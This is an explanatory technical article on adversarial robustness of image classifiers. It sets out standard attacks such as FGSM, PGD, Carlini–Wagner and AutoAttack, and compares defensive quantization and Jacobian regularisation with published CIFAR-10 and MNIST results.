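# Defensive quantization and Jacobian regularisation against adversarial inputs

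## Adversarial inputs, quantization and the input Jacobian

Defensive quantization and Jacobian regularisation are two methods for making neural networks harder to fool with adversarial inputs. An adversarial input contains a small change chosen to make the network misclassify it. For example, shifting each pixel in a photograph of a horse by an amount few people would notice can make the network label it a truck. Researchers have documented the problem since 2013, mostly in image classifiers. Around 2020, the maintainers of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, counted more than 2,000 papers on the topic and said it was still unclear which approaches worked.

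*Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) rounds a network's internal values to a few levels and limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) adds a training penalty on the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its input, without rounding the internal values. Both papers report experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck.

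### Logits, loss and the perturbation budget

A classifier takes an input x, a list of D numbers, and computes K scores, called logits, z₁ to z_K, one for each class. It predicts the class with the largest logit. For CIFAR-10, D is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 and K is 10. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

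Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct class y. This loss is close to zero when p_y is close to 1, and it grows without limit as p_y falls towards zero.

The attacker adds a perturbation Δx to the input, and the perturbation budget ε caps its size, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, whereas the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Lin and colleagues used the ℓ∞ norm with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, which most papers write as 8/255 because they rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1. This budget lets each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image change by about 3% of its range. A perturbation that changes every number by the full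 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. The customary ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is only 0.5, so Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, treats it as the weaker threat. An accuracy figure therefore means very little unless its norm and budget are also given.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. It is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the strongest possible attack within that budget, because another perturbation may succeed on an image where the tested attack failed.

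### The standard attacks

Most attacks start from the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each number in the input. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies the derivatives for training, supplies this one too. Write g for the input gradient. For a small perturbation the loss changes by roughly Σ gᵢΔxᵢ, and if no Δxᵢ may exceed ε, the sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient's sign. That is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

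x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε Σ|gᵢ|. Each of the 3,072 terms can be tiny, but none is negative, so their sum can still be large.

FGSM uses one gradient for the whole distance ε. If the loss surface bends sharply near x, the gradient at x is a poor guide even a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the budget and takes many short sign steps, recomputing the gradient after each step and clipping the result back into the budget. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten steps of 2/255 to generate training attacks and 40 steps for most of their testing.

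DeepFool searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes an image's predicted class, with no fixed limit on its size. At each step, it approximates every logit as a linear function near the current point, uses this approximation to find the closest decision boundary (where another class's logit equals the current class's), and moves the point onto it. It repeats this until the label changes. This gives a distance for each image, and researchers usually average these distances.

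The Carlini–Wagner attack also searches for a small perturbation, but it poses the search as an optimisation problem. Its ℓ2 form minimises ‖Δx‖₂² + c · max(0, z_y − max_{k≠y} z_k). The first term penalises large perturbations. The second is the margin by which the correct logit exceeds the largest other logit, and it is zero once another logit matches or exceeds the correct one. The constant c weights the second term against the first, and the attacker tries several values. Because the margin uses logits instead of softmax probabilities, its gradient remains useful even where the network is so confident that the cross-entropy loss is almost flat. Other attacks can use the margin as their loss, as Bartoldson and colleagues did in their 40-step PGD.

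All four are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker, who has neither, can submit many slightly altered inputs and keep the alterations that push the output towards a wrong answer. The alternative is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes adversarial inputs on a substitute network and submits them to the target. Adversarial inputs for one network tend to fool others too, and Jakubovitz and Giryes point out that keeping a network's structure secret therefore gives limited protection.

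Some defences defeat white-box attacks through gradient masking, where gradient-based attacks fail because the gradients are uninformative, although adversarial inputs still exist nearby. A network with masked gradients can score well under FGSM and PGD and still be fooled by an attacker who needs no gradients or who finds a way to recover useful ones.

### Quantization

To quantize a network is to represent its numbers with a small set of values. Engineers do it to save memory and computation, and the security question came later. The simplest scheme is uniform: choose a range, divide it into equal steps, and round each number to the nearest step. With b bits there are 2ᵇ levels. Lin and colleagues quantized the outputs of ReLU6, a function that sets negative values to 0 and cuts everything above 6 down to 6. For the range from 0 to 6 the rule is

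Q(a) = s · round(a / s), with s = 6 / (2ᵇ − 1)

At 4 bits this gives 16 levels spaced 0.4 apart, so a value of 1.5 becomes 1.6. At 8 bits the spacing is about 0.024, and the rounding error is at most half that.

Quantization can round a network's weights or its activations. Weights are the learned numbers, and they stay the same for every input once training ends, so rounding them changes the network once. Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes for a particular input. A perturbation of the image reaches the output only by changing activations, so rounding can remove the perturbation only if it is applied to the activations. Lin and colleagues therefore concentrated on activation quantization.

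Post-training quantization rounds a network after it has been trained, while quantization-aware training includes the rounding in the network's computation during training so that the weights can adapt to it. Rounding is a step function whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation through it gives no useful gradient. A common remedy is the straight-through estimator (STE), which rounds as usual in the forward pass but treats rounding as the identity in the backward pass. An attacker who backpropagates through the quantized network faces the same problem and can also use the STE.

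### The input Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant

The input Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input. It has one row per class and one column per input number, so for CIFAR-10 it has 10 × 3,072 = 30,720 entries. For ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network with inputs of 224 by 224 pixels has a Jacobian of about 150 million entries. The matrix converts a small input change into the change of the logits:

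Δz ≈ J Δx

The approximation holds near the point where one computes J. In a network of linear layers and ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and pass positive values through, it is exact until the perturbation switches some unit on or off. Its accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 has to be measured experimentally.

The input gradient is easy to confuse with the Jacobian J. By the chain rule, ∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − e), where p is the vector of softmax probabilities and e has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 99.99%, p − e is nearly zero, and so is the input gradient, even if the entries of J are large. A small input gradient can therefore mean that the network is stable around x, or merely that it is very confident at x. Jakubovitz and Giryes penalised J itself, and distinguished their method from an earlier one that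 penalised the gradient of the loss.

J describes amplification at one input, while the Lipschitz constant bounds it across all inputs. It is the smallest k for which ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ k‖x₁ − x₂‖ holds for every pair of inputs. For a network made of layers in sequence, the constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. Twenty layers that each amplify by at most 1.2 could therefore together amplify by up to about 38. If every layer's constant is at most 1, the network's constant is also at most 1.

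A perturbation changes a correct prediction only if it grows enough on its way to the logits to close the gap between the correct class and its nearest rival. To prevent this, defensive quantization tries to stop the growth at each layer and round off what remains, while Jacobian regularisation shrinks the input Jacobian J of the whole network at the training images. A true bound on every layer would hold for all inputs, whereas the Jacobian penalty directly constrains the network only at the training images. But layerwise bounds are often far above the amplification that actually occurs.

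### Adversarial training and AutoAttack

To judge either method one needs a competing defence and a test that is hard to pass by accident. Adversarial training is the competitor. At each training step the network's developers attack the current network, usually with PGD, and train on the attacked images with their correct labels. Formally they look for weights θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_{‖Δx‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + Δx), y) ]

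where the inner maximum is the attacker's problem and E is the average over the training data. The price is computation: Bartoldson and colleagues put one training iteration with a ten-step attack at nine times the cost of an ordinary one. Saving on the inner attack is risky. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained on plain FGSM at 8/255 classified 84.89% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0.00% under a stronger test.

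That stronger test was AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. It runs a fixed set of attacks with no settings to adjust, and an image counts as robustly classified only if it withstands all of them. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a ratio of logit differences. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that changes random square patches. It uses no gradients, so it should help expose defences that only mask them, though a fixed set of attacks can't cover every defence.

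The gap between robust accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack varies, so AutoAttack accuracy can't be estimated by subtracting a fixed amount from a PGD figure. One of the faster training methods in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* had a robust accuracy at 8/255 of 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues, working with large and heavily trained networks, report a gap of only about one point between 40-step PGD and AutoAttack.

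On the RobustBench leaderboard of about 2020, a network trained without a defence had 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The PGD-trained network of Madry and colleagues, from 2018, reached 44.04% under the same attack. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, whose method is related to the Jacobian penalty but not the same, is listed with 93.79% clean and 0.26% robust accuracy.

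Results have improved considerably since then. Bunzel collected all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench in July 2026, and the leaders were as follows.

| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Clean accuracy of that model | Mean robust accuracy of all listed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 76.36% |
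| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 46.69% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these records are about two years old. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set all four by adding an operator to networks that already had adversarial training. The operator replaces any internal value close to its channel's average with the average itself, which resembles a crude quantization with one wide level in the middle. It raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28%, so adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the robustness. Because the operator has zero derivative around the average, some of the extra 1.6 points may come from giving the attack weaker gradients rather than from making the network more robust.

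In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report a higher ImageNet figure that is not on the leaderboard. Their billion-parameter network reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, measured on 5,000 images. They trained it on roughly a thousand times as many images as ImageNet's training set contains.

Robust models are still less accurate on clean images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 99.50% of clean images correctly, about six points more than the most robust one. For robust accuracy at this budget, 100% is the wrong target. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from their training runs to a ceiling near 90%. In a small study with human participants, they estimated that people also classify about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because roughly one image in ten no longer looks like its original class.

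Lin and colleagues, and Jakubovitz and Giryes, published before AutoAttack existed and measured robustness with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and similar attacks. A robust accuracy of 50% in either paper is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than 50% in the table above, even at the same perturbation budget.

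## What rounding does to a small perturbation

Rounding can erase a small change in a value or make it much larger, depending on where the value lies. For example, a 3-bit quantizer on the range from 0 to 6 has eight levels spaced 6/7 (about 0.857) apart: 0, 0.857, 1.714 and so on. Rounding switches from one level to the next at the boundaries halfway between them, at 0.429, 1.286, 2.143 and so on.

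Suppose an activation is 1.20 for the clean image and 1.25 for the attacked one. Both values round to 0.857, so the next layer receives the same number and the perturbation vanishes. If the two values are instead 1.27 and 1.30, the first rounds to 0.857 and the second to 1.714. Rounding has then increased the difference from 0.03 to 0.857, making it about 29 times as large.

### The average case

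To see which effect wins on average, let s be the step between levels and δ a change smaller than s, and assume that values lie evenly spread within the steps. An upward change carries a value across a boundary only if the value started less than δ below it, which happens with probability δ/s. The difference after rounding is then a full step s. Otherwise it is zero. So:

mean difference after rounding = (δ/s) · s = δ

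mean-square difference after rounding = (δ/s) · s² = δs

When δ is smaller than the step s, rounding increases the mean-square difference from δ² to δs, a factor of s/δ. With δ = 0.03 and s = 0.857, the factor is about 29, and the ℓ2 length of the perturbation across a whole layer grows by the square root of that, about 5.3. When δ is larger than s, and equals a whole number of steps plus a remainder r, the mean-square difference after rounding is δ² + r(s − r), which is never less than δ².

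Rounding leaves the mean difference at δ, which doesn't help the defender either. A layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, so many small changes with the right signs add up, as they do in FGSM. Rounding removes most of these changes and makes a few large, but their expected total is the same.

Rounding therefore helps only where values lie away from the boundaries. If a share q of the values crosses a boundary, the mean-square difference after rounding is qs², which is less than δ² only if q is less than (δ/s)². For a change of a tenth of a step, rounding helps only if fewer than 1% of the values cross, but 10% would cross if the values were evenly spread. The survey *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) warns more generally that a badly built filter of this kind may enlarge the perturbation.

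### Rounding the input pixels

Handwritten digits are well suited to rounding because most pixels in MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28 greyscale digits, are nearly black or nearly white. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) rounded each pixel uniformly on a scale from 0 to 1 before passing the image to an unchanged network. At 1 bit the only boundary is at 0.5, so a change of 0.30 can't affect the rounded value of a pixel that starts below 0.20 or above 0.80. Accuracy on clean digits fell only from 99.43% to 99.33%. On 100 digits altered by an ℓ∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%.

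Rounding CIFAR-10's colour photographs to 4 bits per channel gave mixed results. Accuracy rose from 0% to 84% under the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack, but only from 15% to 21% under FGSM. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94.84% to 93.11%. Xu and colleagues suspected that rounding helped less against FGSM because its perturbations were larger, with an average ℓ2 length of 0.86 against about 0.3 for Carlini–Wagner. Rounding also failed against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount, because a pixel that goes from black to white crosses the rounding boundary wherever that boundary is.

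All these attackers computed their perturbations on the network without rounding. Xu and colleagues acknowledged this and did not propose rounding alone as a defence. They pointed out that an attacker can set every pixel of an image to either 0.49 or 0.51, which people see as uniform grey, and 1-bit rounding will turn it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker wants. They proposed a detector that runs the network on the original image and on rounded or smoothed copies, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Against attackers unaware of it, the detector caught 98% of successful adversarial inputs on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it relied mostly on the smoothing filters, since rounding alone caught 45% at its best setting.

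Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, replaced each input pixel value between 0 and 1 with L numbers, the k-th of which is 1 if the value exceeds k/L and 0 if it doesn't. With L = 10, pixels of 0.37 and 0.32 both become three ones followed by seven zeros, so the encoding discards the same kind of detail as rounding to ten levels. Buckman and colleagues reported that accuracy under the strongest white-box attack then known rose from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10, with no loss on clean images, and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST.

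### Attacks that take the rounding into account

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested rounding with an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence. They modified their search to check whether each candidate image still fooled the network after rounding. Against 1-bit rounding on MNIST, the strongest setting, the attack succeeded on every image. The perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 3.86, compared with 1.38 without rounding. Rounding therefore made the necessary perturbations nearly three times as large on average, though He and colleagues still considered them very small.

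Xu and colleagues ran a version of this attack against their full MNIST detector. It succeeded on 68% of images when the perturbation could be any size, and on 1% after they clipped the perturbations to 0.3 per pixel. Clipping a finished perturbation is a weaker attack than searching within the limit from the start, so the 1% probably understates how often an attack within that limit could succeed.

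In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested pixel rounding on five datasets with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). This attack generalises the STE by replacing the rounding in the backward pass with a smooth function, which need not be the identity. Some of their results follow, all for ℓ∞ budgets. The MNIST budget is on a scale from 0 to 1.

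| Dataset, training and budget | Levels per channel | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary, 0.3 | 256 (no rounding) | 99.17% | 0.00% |
| MNIST, ordinary, 0.3 | 2 | 98.76% | 75.39% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 2/255 | 256 (no rounding) | 95.01% | 4.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 2/255 | 16 | 92.71% | 6.72% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 2/255 | 2 | 38.30% | 18.05% |
| CIFAR-10, retrained on rounded images, 2/255 | 2 | 80.38% | 46.44% |
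| CIFAR-10, adversarial, 8/255 | 256 (no rounding) | 87.25% | 45.50% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, 8/255 | 16 | 87.09% | 47.11% |

On MNIST the gain remained. On CIFAR-10, rounding to 16 levels (4 bits), which had seemed very effective against an unaware attacker, added about 2.5 points of robust accuracy. Retraining the network on two-level images helped far more, but it lowered clean accuracy by nearly 15 points, and the perturbation budget was only 2/255. Adversarial training without rounding reached about the same robust accuracy at four times that budget, with higher clean accuracy.

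Chen and colleagues explained the difference by counting the pixels an attacker can push across a rounding boundary. The median MNIST image has about 47 such pixels out of 784. For CIFAR-10, they rounded each pixel to one of 300 colours, but the attacker could still choose among roughly 300²⁷⁶ rounded versions of the median image.

When few pixels can cross a rounding threshold, one can list every rounded image the attacker could produce and run the network on each. If the network labels them all correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed. Chen and colleagues proved robustness this way for 96.43% of 10,000 MNIST test images at a budget of 0.1. This is a lower bound on robust accuracy, unlike a figure measured with a particular attack. At a budget of 0.3, the lists were too long to check for most images, and the proof covered only 4.31%.

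The pixel values of photographs don't form separate clusters, so the defender must choose between a few widely spaced levels, which destroy detail that the network needs, and many closely spaced levels, which put a boundary near almost every pixel value. Choosing the levels from the most common colours in the training images didn't solve this problem. With 300 such colours, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 7.60% at 2/255. Thermometer encoding has the same weakness because it also reduces each pixel to one of L levels, and Chen and colleagues report that it also did poorly on CIFAR-10 under BPDA.

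### Error amplification inside the network

The budget caps the perturbation at the input, but inside the network there is no such limit, because each layer transforms the perturbation before the next rounding step. Lin and colleagues measured what rounding does there. They took 128 random CIFAR-10 test images and recorded the activations after the first convolutional layer, A for the clean image and A′ for the attacked one. They then computed the normalised distance

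D = ‖A − A′‖₂ / ‖A‖₂

once for the activations as they were and once after rounding them to 3 bits, while varying ε from 1 to 8 pixel levels. For small budgets rounding reduced the distance. Above about 3 levels it increased it. At the customary budget of 8, rounding therefore already does harm at the first layer.

The benefit at small budgets does not fit the average case worked out earlier, in which rounding enlarges the smallest changes by the largest factor. The activations were probably spread unevenly, with few close to a rounding boundary. ReLU6 is a likely cause, since it turns every negative value into 0, and at 3 bits the nearest boundary to 0 is 0.43 away. A small perturbation leaves those activations at 0 after rounding. A larger one lifts some past 0.43, and rounding then moves them to 0.857, enlarging the change by up to a factor of two.

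Lin and colleagues computed the distance at the input of each convolutional layer in a quantized VGG-16, a network that applies its layers in a simple sequence, and found that it also grew with depth, more steeply with fewer bits. They call this error amplification. A layer enlarges the perturbation, which pushes more activations across rounding boundaries. Rounding turns each crossing into a change of at least one full step, which the next layer can enlarge again. Defensive quantization is meant to break this cycle by limiting how much each layer amplifies the perturbation.

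The amplification depends heavily on the direction of the perturbation. Random noise of up to 8 pixel levels lowered the accuracy of an ordinary, unquantized network from 94.8% to 91%, while FGSM with the same limit lowered it to 39%.

### The cost for ordinary quantized networks

That network was a 28-layer Wide ResNet with ten times the usual number of channels per layer. Lin and colleagues also trained versions of it without the defensive penalty, with activations rounded to between 1 and 5 bits, and attacked each version with FGSM at ε = 8 on the CIFAR-10 test set.

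| Activation precision | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% |
| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% |
| 3 bits | 92.8% | 14.1% |
| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% | 9.0% |

At 5 bits, the network lost 0.1 points of accuracy on clean images and 9.1 points under attack, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the damage. VGG-16 lost about 25 points under attack at the same precision.

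FGSM is a weak attack, so the full-precision network's 39.3% accuracy greatly overstates its robustness. PGD with the same perturbation limit reduced the network's accuracy to 1%. All the networks in the table are therefore easy to fool, and coarser rounding makes them easier to fool in a single step. The drop in accuracy doesn't seem to be caused by how FGSM computes gradients through the rounding. Lin and colleagues also transferred adversarial inputs from a separately trained VGG-16, and the quantized networks still did worse than the full-precision one.

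Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, found no such loss under FGSM when they rounded both weights and activations in a smaller convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 (close to 8/255), accuracy under FGSM was 12% at full precision and 17% to 19% at 2, 3 and 4 bits. The different network and rounding scheme may account for part of the disagreement. Bernhard and colleagues also concluded that quantization masks gradients and so weakens FGSM, which would make the quantized networks look more robust than they are. They also ran SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone, and it reduced accuracy to 0% at full precision and at all three bit widths.

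Rounding does less damage in a network that has been adversarially trained. Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on PGD adversarial inputs, once at full precision and once with 2-bit ReLU6 activations. Rounding lowered clean accuracy from 83.47% to 78.97% and accuracy under white-box PGD from 50.51% to 48.90%. Accuracy fell more under a transfer attack, from 65.58% to 59.44%.

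## Defensive quantization: the method and its results

Lin and colleagues presented defensive quantization (DQ) at ICLR 2019, a machine-learning conference. They kept the ordinary rounding of activations and added a term to the training loss that limits each layer's amplification.

### One quantized block

The network consists of repeated blocks of four operations. The first, a convolution, slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. Most kernels in these networks are 3 by 3, so each output depends on nine neighbouring positions in every input channel.

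The second operation, batch normalisation, rescales each channel:

y = γ(x − m)/d + c

Here m and d are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and c are numbers the network learns. At test time all four are constants, so batch normalisation multiplies the channel by γ/d and shifts it. ReLU6 and the quantizer then clip and round the result. Lin and colleagues left the weights at full precision, so the networks they tested need as much storage for weights as ordinary networks.

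To train through the rounding they used the straight-through estimator, which they wrote as

y = x + stop_gradient[Q(x) − x]

The stop_gradient function returns its argument unchanged but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant. In the forward pass the two x's cancel and leave Q(x). In the backward pass only the first x has a derivative, which is 1. Attacks on the finished network use the same substitute gradient.

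### How amplification compounds

For a network with layers φ₁ to φ_L, the product bound on the Lipschitz constant is

Lip(f) ≤ Lip(φ₁) · Lip(φ₂) · … · Lip(φ_L)

Over 28 layers, a factor of 1.2 per layer gives a bound of 1.2²⁸, or about 165, so a CIFAR-10 perturbation of 8/255, with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, can grow to 287 at the logits. With a factor of 0.95, the bound is 0.95²⁸, or about 0.24, and the same perturbation stays below 0.42. Even a factor of 1.05 gives a bound of 3.9.

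A perturbation reaches such a ceiling only if it points in the direction that each layer amplifies most, which is unlikely across 28 layers.

If the whole network had a Lipschitz constant of 1, one could prove robustness for many images. The gap between two logits changes most when one rises and the other falls by the same amount, so it can change by at most √2 times the length of the perturbation. For a budget of 8/255, this limit is about 2.46, so no perturbation within the budget could change the label of an image whose correct logit leads all others by more than that.

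The gaps between logits matter as much as the Lipschitz constant. Dividing the last layer's weights by ten makes the network amplify perturbations ten times less, but it also shrinks every gap tenfold, so exactly the same attacks succeed. A Lipschitz penalty therefore helps only if training can keep the gaps wide while reducing the amplification.

### The orthogonality penalty

For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is W's largest singular value. The singular values σᵢ are the factors by which W stretches or shrinks its input along a set of perpendicular directions. Lin and colleagues considered it too expensive to compute them for every layer during training, and borrowed a substitute from Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*. If the rows of W are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, every non-zero singular value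 equals 1, and one can check that condition with a single matrix product. The training loss becomes

L = L_CE + (β/2) Σ ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖²

where L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, I is the identity matrix, the sum runs over all weight matrices, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

If the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, then up to a constant each term equals Σ(σᵢ² − 1)². A singular value of 2 contributes 9, a value of 1.2 contributes 0.19 and a value of 0.95 contributes 0.01. But a value of 0.5 contributes 0.56, so the penalty also penalizes layers that shrink their input, even though non-expansion only requires singular values of at most 1.

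Lin and colleagues flattened each four-dimensional convolution kernel (output channels, input channels, height and width) into a matrix W with one row per output channel. In the last stage of their Wide ResNet, a 3-by-3 kernel with 640 input and 640 output channels becomes a matrix of 640 rows and 5,760 columns. This matrix can't satisfy WᵀW = I, because WᵀW is 5,760 by 5,760 but has rank at most 640. The rank limit only adds a constant to the loss, which doesn't change the gradient, so training still makes the rows orthogonal.

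Cisse and colleagues didn't add the penalty to the loss. After each ordinary training step, they applied a separate correction:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This correction moves each singular value from σ to σ + βσ(1 − σ²). With the CIFAR setting of β = 0.0003, a value of 1.2 moves only to about 1.1998, but training repeats the correction nearly 400 times per epoch (one pass through the training data). In a fully connected network trained this way, the singular values clustered tightly around 1, whereas ordinary training left them widely spread.

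Residual networks need a further change. An ordinary residual block outputs x + F(x), its input plus a transformed copy. Even if F has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, so the 12 blocks of a 28-layer Wide ResNet could amplify a perturbation by a factor of 2¹² = 4,096. Cisse and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average, α₁x + α₂F(x), with non-negative coefficients that add up to 1. The network learns the coefficients, and training moves them to the nearest allowed pair after each step. For example, coefficients of 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.6 and 0.4. Lin and colleagues adopted this method for their residual networks.

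The weighted average mattered. Cisse and colleagues tested a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at several strengths. When the perturbation's length was about 1% of the image's, accuracy was 76.62% for the ordinary network, 78.79% with orthogonal weights alone and 81.76% with orthogonal weights and the weighted average. At about 2.2%, orthogonal weights alone lowered accuracy from 67.21% to 61.38%, while both changes together raised it to 69.10%. These attacks are weak by current standards. A full 8/255 perturbation is about 6% of the length of an image with pixel values near the middle of the range, and Cisse and colleagues reported no results with a multi-step attack.

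### What the penalty does not bound

Because the penalty is soft, training balances it against the cross-entropy loss, and the trained layers can have singular values somewhat above 1. Even small excesses compound over 28 layers, as in the earlier example with a factor of 1.05.

Flattening the kernel creates a larger gap. For example, a 3-by-3 kernel with one input channel, one output channel and all nine weights equal to 1/3 flattens to a single row of length √(9 × 1/9) = 1, so its penalty is zero. Yet when the input has the same value v everywhere, each output away from the edges is 9 × v/3 = 3v, and three such layers in a row would amplify the input 27-fold.

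Cisse and colleagues accounted for the fact that a convolution uses each input value in several overlapping windows. For one-dimensional kernels of width w, they proved that the convolution's Lipschitz constant is at most √w times the norm of the flattened matrix. The same argument gives a factor of √9 = 3 for 3-by-3 kernels. They divided each convolution's output by the corresponding factor to restore a bound of 1. Lin and colleagues describe no such division. In *Gradient $\ell_1$ Regularization for Quantization Robustness*, Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020) raise the same problem about penalties on flattened kernels. They cite Sedghi and colleagues, who found that the singular values of the flattened kernel can be very different from the convolution's true norm.

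Batch normalisation weakens the link further. The penalty covers the weight matrices but not the scale γ or the standard deviation d of a kernel's outputs, so a block can amplify wherever γ/d exceeds 1. Halving all the weights in a kernel halves d, and the block still computes the same function. Shrinking the weights therefore can't reduce amplification in these blocks. The penalty probably works by evening out the singular values, so that a block amplifies the direction an attacker would choose little more than a typical one.

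The rounding step has no finite Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small change in its input can change its output by a full step. At 1 bit, the setting Lin and colleagues used for most of their tests, the levels are 0 and 6, so an activation that rises from 2.99 to 3.01 rounds to 6 instead of 0. The product bound therefore applies only to the network without rounding. Rounding can add up to one step to the change in each activation.

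Singular values measure amplification in the ℓ2 norm, but both papers tested ℓ∞ attacks. Cisse and colleagues pointed out that ℓ∞ robustness calls for a different constraint, in which the absolute values of the weights in each row add up to less than 1, but did not test it.

A small penalty doesn't guarantee robustness, but the penalty could still improve it. The case for DQ therefore depends on the experiments.

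### Separating the penalty from the rounding

Lin and colleagues repeated their FGSM test of the 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, using three strengths of the penalty. The table shows the accuracy of the full-precision network, followed by the best and average accuracy of the five quantized versions.

| β | Clean, full precision | FGSM, full precision | FGSM, best quantized | FGSM, average of 1 to 5 bits |
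|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no DQ) | 94.8% | 39.3% | 30.2% (5 bits) | 16.2% |
| 0.0003 | 95.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% (1 bit) | 40.7% |
| 0.0006 | 95.6% | 45.7% | 48.3% (1 bit) | 45.7% |
| 0.001 | 95.9% | 49.1% | 51.8% (5 bits) | 50.9% |

At β = 0.001, the full-precision network gains 9.8 points under FGSM. Rounding adds at most another 2.7 points, at the best of the five bit widths. Averaged over the bit widths, rounding subtracts 1.1 points at the weakest penalty, makes no difference at the middle one and adds 1.8 points at the strongest. Lin and colleagues argued that fewer bits should help more because wider steps can absorb larger perturbations. The results at the two weaker penalties roughly fit this, but at β = 0.001 the 5-bit network did slightly better than the 1-bit one.

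Even the 9.8 points may not come from the penalty alone. The DQ networks also average their residual branches instead of summing them, and the results of Cisse and colleagues suggest that averaging can account for several points.

The improvement over ordinary quantized networks is much larger. Accuracy under FGSM rises from 19.0% to 49.8% at 4 bits, and from 9.0% to 51.3% at 1 bit, so DQ repairs the damage that ordinary rounding does under this attack. *Improving security as artificial intelligence moves to smartphones*, published by MIT News in April 2019, quotes Song Han as claiming that the technique can make compressed models more robust than full-precision ones. The table supports this against the ordinary full-precision network, which reaches 39.3%, but most of the advantage disappears when that network gets the same penalty. The article describes the effect of the constraint as "small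 performance gains in an attack".

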